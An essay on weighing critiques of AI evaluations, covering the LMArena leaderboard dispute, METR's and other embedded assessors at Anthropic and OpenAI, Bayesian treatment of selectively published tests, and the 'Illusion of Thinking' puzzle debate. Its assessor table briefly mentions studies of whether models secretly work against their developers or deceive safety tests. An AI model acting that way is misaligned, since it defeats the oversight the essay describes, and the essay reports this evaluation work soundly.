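LMArena had a stronger objection to the claim about training. An AI judge, rather than human voters, decided the win rates of 23.5% and 49.9%, so they didn't show how much the same training would raise a score on the site. The small model also did no better on a standard test of general knowledge. The experiment suggests that companies can tune a model to please this kind of audience, but the "more than doubled" win rate is not an estimate of how much Google or OpenAI gained.

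The two sides disagreed about the share of open models partly because they counted different things. "The Leaderboard Illusion" put fully open-source models at 8.8% of the total. LMArena said open models made up 40.9%, because it included open-weight models like Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, whose makers withhold the training data or restrict how people use them.

No disinterested group could recheck the data as Krewski's team had, because only LMArena held the complete records of private tests. "The Leaderboard Illusion" identified many of the hidden models by asking them who made them, which is an unreliable method. LMArena didn't dispute that Meta and others had tested many versions privately, but nobody without a stake has analyzed all the votes to work out how many points the practice added.

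"The Leaderboard Illusion" took months to prepare, and LMArena answered it within days. The challenge did some good, because people who read rankings now have a reason to ask how many versions a company tried. LMArena said it would mark retired models more clearly and change how it chose which models to show. It had already promised tighter rules after the Llama 4 episode. But it rejected a demand to publish the scores of private versions, saying the public couldn't use those models.

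LMArena's own commercial interests have also changed. It started as a university project, raised $100 million from investors weeks after the dispute, and then began selling evaluations to AI companies. By January 2026, when it shortened its name to Arena, investors valued it at $1.7 billion. It has good reason to be fair, because its ranking is worth little if people stop trusting it. But the companies it ranks are now also its customers.

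### Who pays for the AI referees

OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark without the contributors' knowledge. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have insisted on being open earlier, and said its contract had stopped it from revealing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced o3. It also began withholding some solutions from OpenAI to check for scores that came from having seen the answers.

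In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 could solve over 25% of the problems. Epoch AI tested the version released in April 2025 and published a score of about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a different version of the model or a different set of problems, so the lower score did not prove that OpenAI's claim was false. Publishing the score was still reassuring, because an evaluator willing to do anything to please its funder would have withheld it. But it did not address the contributors' complaint, which was about secrecy.

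#### METR's access to Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team "employee-like access." Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, lists the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

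An assessment that METR had begun in August allowed broader redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether its conclusions depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

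METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measure, based on Anthropic's benchmark scores, put the speed-up at 1.9 times, but other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4. These figures show readers how uncertain the estimate is, but not why METR settled on a figure near two.

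Anthropic said it had removed the information because it could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and a company worried about a race would have a safety reason as well as a commercial one for withholding it. But when a committee of British MPs asked for the full report, Anthropic refused. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, told the committee's chair that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the removals made it "hard for others to verify METR's work."

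Harvard also had data it couldn't publish, but it let a second team see them. Anthropic could do the same without revealing anything to competitors. It could show another evaluator the evidence METR saw, under the same duty of confidentiality, and let that evaluator say only whether it reached the same conclusion.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. Donations fund METR, which said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It would therefore not lose a customer by publishing something unwelcome, but it could lose its access, which Anthropic gives voluntarily.

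In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and friendships that would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

The point about authority is hard to answer, and the one about staff has some support. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. But METR still disagreed with Anthropic, if modestly, on a point where Anthropic would have preferred support. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low,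 but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, although Anthropic said they hadn't.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can remove confidential information from what they publish and can ask them to delay it. The other terms vary:

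| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, including the questions it couldn't answer | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own evidence, to use what staff say |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings as the work goes on | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
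| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | Its assessment | Covers one run at first |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests catch deception and similar behaviour | A report on released models | Can't publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce has explained its terms most fully. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the company's management will see the parts withheld from the public.

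The restriction on internal models is serious. Transluce will have access to at least one, which may well be more capable than any model the public can use. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked on released models but failed on that one, its public report would have to omit the failure, which is the more important result.

Apollo's agreement deals better with unwelcome results. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove material simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the pilot. They let readers know when a report is incomplete,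 even though the missing evidence stays unavailable to them.

Goodfire is the hardest of the four to regard as neutral. It uses its own platform to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but Goodfire isn't at arm's length from a company that has tried to buy it.

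Sam Altman had promised outside researchers employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that promise, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the organisations involved are credible. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

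#### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that deadline. The companies agreed to the audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

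Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording leaves each company to negotiate what its auditor may publish, remove or delay, and the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI show how much these terms can differ. An auditor for any of the six companies could do careful work and still have no right to make its findings public.

Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation." Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it would lose business if its evaluators' findings frightened those customers away. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.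 That rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover an interest in the success of AI generally.

The six companies could instead pay into a common fund in proportion to revenue, with the government matching their contributions, and let an independent board assign evaluators. No company could then choose a lenient auditor or cut off a strict one. Having rivals test each other's models would not achieve this alone, because when OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025, each chose its own tests.

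A fund would still need funders with opposed interests, like the vehicle makers and the EPA that fund the Health Effects Institute. The six companies compete, but they would all benefit from a report that AI is safe enough to sell. The government's half of the money would help only if the officials in charge wanted to hear about problems, and an administration eager for its own companies to win might not. The fund's board would also need a right to publish that neither the companies nor the government could take away, with a short, specific list of what a company may remove.

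## How far a critique should change a reader's mind

Few disputes about AI are reviewed by a neutral body like the Health Effects Institute, so readers usually have to judge a critique themselves. Knowing that the critic has something to gain doesn't tell them how much of the critique to believe. They need to separate what they can check from what they have to trust, then ask how likely the critic would have been to publish the same result if the criticized claim were sound.

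### Arguments and testimony

Suppose a company that sells chatbot filters writes that a popular chatbot gives dangerous answers to requests in French, and prints one of the requests. Readers can check this argument by typing the request in, whatever the company's motives. The company adds that 40% of its 500 French requests got through, but it doesn't publish them. This figure is testimony, only as reliable as its source, because readers have to trust that the company counted honestly and didn't leave out another 500 requests in German that the chatbot refused.

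An *ad hominem* is an attack on a speaker rather than on what the speaker said. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock describes the circumstantial ad hominem, which attributes an opponent's position to self-interest or dogmatic bias. This kind is common in commercial disputes, and introductory logic books typically treat it as a fallacy. Walton (2012), in *Personal attack in argumentation*, says that such attacks are not always fallacious, and Scientific American reports his view that fallacies like this one are corruptions of good arguments.

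In a commercial dispute, the legitimate use of an ad hominem argument is to warn about testimony. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that doubting a claim made on someone's say-so is a response to a statement, not to an argument. The filter company's motive is therefore a fair reply to its 40% figure but not to the printed request. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss a more aggressive move, in which one side says the other's situation makes it inappropriate for them to criticize at all. In AI, accepting that move would rule out criticism from most of the people with the skill and equipment to test a model.

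A published test usually combines an argument about the runs the critic reported with the critic's testimony that there were no others worth mentioning.

### What a selected result is worth

Bayes' rule, which the simulated researchers used to revise their beliefs, is simplest with odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Take the hypothesis that a company has inflated a claim about its model. Suppose a test shows a flaw with probability 0.8 if the claim is inflated and 0.2 if it is sound. A neutral critic picks one test, runs it once and finds a flaw. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so a reader who started at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the claim is inflated.

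Suppose a competitor instead tries five independent designs and publishes if any of them shows a flaw. A sound claim would pass all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The ratio is then (1 − 0.2⁵) / (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 1.5, so the same reader should move only to about 60%, even though the two critics could publish identical, accurate articles.

| Designs tried | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the claim is inflated, starting from 50% |
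|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 53% |

The ratio never falls below 1, so although selection can make a genuine result almost worthless, it can't turn the result into evidence for the claimant. It is therefore also a mistake to believe the opposite of whatever a competitor says.

Readers seldom know how many designs a critic tried. Someone who thinks one and five are equally likely should end up about 67% confident that the claim is inflated. The starting point also matters. A reader who gave the claim only a 10% chance of being inflated would move to 31% after the neutral test and 14% after the competitor's. The competitor gains less from trying five designs if they are small variations on one idea, because they will tend to succeed or fail together. The surveys of economists measured how much trust readers withdraw on average, but the right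 amount depends on details like these.

### Restoring the lost weight

A critic can recover the full ratio of 4 by naming one design before running it and promising to publish the result either way. Outsiders need to be able to verify the plan's date, because otherwise they have only the critic's word that the plan came first.

Publishing the transcripts of all five tests is better still, because readers can then count the failures and the successes. Each test that shows a flaw multiplies the odds by 4, and each test that doesn't divides them by 4:

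| Tests out of five that show a flaw | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/64 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | 80% |
| 4 | 64 | 98.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 99.9% |

The headline "Our test found a flaw" would be true in every row, although the evidence in the first two favours the claimant. Readers who saw transcripts of only the successful test could confirm that it took place, but they couldn't tell which row applied.

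Having an outsider repeat the published test helps when the critic's result might have been luck. If the outsider finds the flaw again, the ratio rises from 1.5 to about 6, and the reader's confidence in the critique should rise to 86%. If the flaw doesn't reappear, that confidence should fall to 27%. But some tests would show a "flaw" in any model, and repeating them exactly would reproduce the same error. The outsider then has to change something the critic chose, as Chase Brower did when he gave AISLE's models the repaired code.

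### Concessions and silence

Likelihood ratios also explain why a company's admission against its own interest counts for more than a boast. Suppose a company says its product found every flaw in a test. If there was a 90% chance it would say this if it were true, and a 30% chance if it were an exaggeration, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose the company says its product missed half the flaws. There might be only a 30% chance it would admit this if it were true, but perhaps a 1% chance it would say so if it weren't, which gives a ratio of 30. These numbers are invented, but companies generally volunteer bad news less often than good news, and they have much less reason to make it up.

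A concession supports only the fact conceded. A company may also concede a minor point to win trust for a major claim, much as the surgeon in Sah's experiment seemed more expert after admitting his bias. If a critic concedes an error only after outsiders have proved it, readers learn little more from the concession.

A competitor's silence can also be evidence. Suppose a competitor would publish a refutation with probability 0.6 if a claim were inflated, and an unfair attack with probability 0.1 if it were sound. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, so a reader who started at even odds should lower the probability that the claim is inflated to about 31%.

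A competitor's silence is informative only if the competitor knew of the claim, could test it, was free to publish, had time and stood to gain. Silence means almost nothing under a licence that forbids comparisons, like those in the AlphaChip dispute. It also means little when the competitor makes the same kind of claim about its own products. Silence is most informative when everyone knows that the silent party holds the evidence, which is when the unravelling argument applies.

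### An order for the checks

The following checks run roughly from the quickest to the slowest, and an early one sometimes makes the rest unnecessary.

1. **State the exact claim under attack.** Copy it from the claimant, with the version of the model and the conditions. If the critic has attacked a stronger claim that nobody made, the critique may be accurate and still change nothing.
2. **Compare the tasks.** Vidoc and Semgrep reached opposite headlines largely because they divided the same file differently.
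3. **Check the baseline and the scoring.** Work out what a perfect system would score on the test, and what a useless one would.
4. **Count the attempts.** Include the models, designs and answers that the critic left out, if there is any way to find them.
5. **Look for reruns.** Note who did them and what they changed.
6. **Read the caveats.** Then write a headline that is consistent with them.
7. **See who could answer, and whether they did.** Read the answer before deciding.
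8. **Trace later citations to the original.** Use its latest version, since the authors may have corrected it.

The critic's employer matters mainly at the fourth and seventh steps. The others are about the work itself.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), a paper by six Apple researchers, critiques reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. It reports that these models suffer "a complete accuracy collapse" once puzzles become hard enough. Apple develops its own AI models, so it could gain from doubts about its competitors' best ones.

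#### The claim and the puzzles

The paper makes three claims of increasing strength. The first is that the models' accuracy on four puzzles falls to almost zero once the puzzles pass a certain size. The second is that the models can't reliably carry out an algorithm even when someone gives it to them. The third is that current methods may be encountering "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning." Many people took the paper as proof of an even stronger claim, that the models don't reason at all, as Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) recall in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*.

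In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap places along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

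The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, had to write out every puzzle move without tools. This differs from the mathematics and programming tests on which developers usually report scores. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks."

#### Scoring and attempts

One wrong move made the whole answer count as a failure. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would therefore solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and practically none with ten disks, even though its skill at each move stayed the same. Shojaee and colleagues answered part of this objection by turning off random sampling in DeepSeek-R1, and its score still collapsed at eight disks. Random sampling therefore wasn't the main cause, but a model can make occasional mistakes without it.

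River Crossing had a worse problem. The researchers used a boat that held three people, which makes puzzles with six or more pairs impossible to solve. A perfect reasoner and a hopeless one would both score zero on these puzzles, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the failures are no evidence of how well the models reason.

The researchers say they analysed 25 answers per model at each size, after filtering out those in the wrong format. They don't say how many they discarded. The number they kept must have varied, because they report that DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, which is possible with 22 answers, for example, but not with 25. Readers can't tell whether the discarded answers included ones in which a model gave up early.

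#### A rebuttal with its own errors

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out the impossible puzzles that same month. Lawsen disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes a later explanation that the rebuttal was meant as "obvious satire." Anyone can check the point about the boat with a short program, so none of this affects it.

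It does affect how far to trust Lawsen's experiment. He asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported "very high accuracy" without giving the number of trials. He says in a footnote that he couldn't afford enough trials for good statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably common in the models' training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. Both tests are legitimate, but Lawsen's measures whether a model knows the method, while Shojaee's measures whether it can carry out the steps itself.

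In his first version, Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of tokens. He assumed that they had to rewrite the complete list of moves at every step, so the text would grow with the square of the number of moves. On that assumption, a limit of 64,000 tokens would stop them at six or seven disks, close to where they had failed. Readers told him that the models didn't rewrite the list at each step. He had also given the length of a move as five tokens, while his formulas used ten.

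In the corrected version, a model writes the list once and has room for 12 or 13 disks. The eight-disk list needs only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes "well before these theoretical limits," and argues that models choose to stop early. He quotes a model's output saying it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. That could explain answers that break off, but it doesn't explain illegal moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in eight-disk puzzles typically came at about the fortieth or fiftieth.

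Apple's researchers revised their paper too. They dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, which is almost exactly the limit in Lawsen's corrected calculation. They also dropped River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, but they never said that those puzzles had been impossible. Lawsen's concession is more useful than their revision because he stated the error plainly and lost his main argument by doing so. Still, Apple's researchers are right that the models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

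Their defence of the second claim is weaker. To show that the models couldn't follow instructions, they gave them an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and another for Checker Jumping, and performance hardly changed. But the Checker Jumping algorithm consists of trying every possible move and backing out of dead ends, so the models still had to search for the solution.

The revised paper also prints a Blocks World prompt that asks for a sequence of moves. Lawsen quotes the prompt as asking for the *minimum* sequence. Finding the minimum is a much harder problem, although the researchers accepted any valid solution. A reader who has only the revised version can't see why he objected.

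#### Reruns, replies and citations

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who work at Spain's national research council, reran two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each set-up. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. Those puzzles are easier than they sound, because two pairs can row over and one pair can row back until everyone is across. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

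For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer couldn't be the obstacle. The model still failed at around eight disks. Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, but Apple's researchers were right that running out of room for the answer didn't explain the other failures. The rerun used a different model, so it supports the general pattern in Apple's results but doesn't verify Apple's scores for Claude or DeepSeek.

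Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that moved the disks and showed them the new position. The models did worse with the tool than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often got stuck in loops. The researchers didn't repeat their trials, so chance may have affected the results.

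The developers of the tested models were in the best position to answer Apple's critique. OpenAI, for instance, could read o3-mini's full reasoning, while Apple's researchers could not. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues name Lawsen, rather than any of the developers, as the leader of the defence. If the developers stayed out of the argument, that is only weak evidence that they had no good answer. Anthropic and OpenAI already had newer models, including two that Lawsen used, and had little to gain by defending the old ones.

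In October 2025, Su and colleagues repeated Lawsen's abandoned estimate, which assumes that each move takes five tokens and that the text grows with the square of the number of moves. Their printed formula for the largest solvable puzzle gives 13 disks, but they state the answer as seven or eight. Their own experiment contradicted the estimate, because no model reached even a 30,000-token limit, and they concluded that length wasn't the main problem. Someone who knew Lawsen's rebuttal only from their summary would think he still believed the estimate he had withdrawn.

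#### How far to move

A reader should be nearly certain that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in long lists of exact moves, because people outside Apple reproduced its result twice. The results on the impossible puzzles shouldn't change anyone's mind. The Tower of Hanoi results are decent evidence that models can't follow an algorithm, but the Checker Jumping results are poor evidence for that claim.

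However striking the graph looks, it should only slightly shift a reader's confidence in the claim about fundamental barriers. A model with no general ability to reason would probably fail at eight disks, but so would a model that reasons well and makes one mistake in every hundred moves. Because the failure is about equally likely in both cases, its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### What newer models have shown

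Later models have passed some of these tests. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed at block-stacking problems, and that Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan. Apple's researchers had found that earlier models wrote less reasoning as puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed, and had suggested that this was a basic limit.

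The collapse persists on other puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on easy versions but fell abruptly as the puzzles got harder, often by more than 50%. The paper's program for checking Checker Jumping solutions accepts a jump over a piece of the same colour, which the rules forbid, but that mistake could only raise the models' scores.

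Their interpretation is harder to accept. They reason that accuracy should fall gradually if a model is reasoning and abruptly if it is matching patterns. Yet they also say that the chance of solving a puzzle is roughly *p* to the power of the number of moves, where *p* is the chance of getting one move right. By that formula, a small, constant error rate also produces an abrupt fall, so an abrupt fall can't show whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

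Tools make a large difference. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two recent models, Sol and Opus, on circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, Sol solved all ten of the shallowest problems and Opus solved six, and both collapsed on deeper ones. When they could write and run code, both solved all ten shallow problems, and the collapse on deeper ones was much less severe.

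In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million steps, without a mistake. They gave each step to a separate call of a model and repeated the call until one answer was ahead by a set number of votes. They also threw out answers with signs of trouble, such as the wrong format. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a lead of four votes cuts the error rate to about one in 96 million steps, by their formula. The method would then solve the whole puzzle about 99% of the time.

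Small models without special reasoning training were good enough. This suggests that many failures on long puzzles are slips that a second opinion would catch, although the researchers divided the task into steps for the models. Most of the researchers work at the AI lab of Cognizant, which builds AI systems for other businesses. Their conclusion that such systems can succeed without better models suits their employer, much as a similar conclusion suited AISLE. But a computer can easily check a list of a million moves, so a reader doesn't have to take their word for the result.

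Researchers still disagree about whether what these models do counts as reasoning, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science "far from settled." Losing track in a long puzzle doesn't show that a model can't reason, since most people would also lose their place somewhere in 255 disk moves. A buyer can act before the debate is resolved. For work that takes thousands of exact steps, the model should write and run a program, or something else should check each step.
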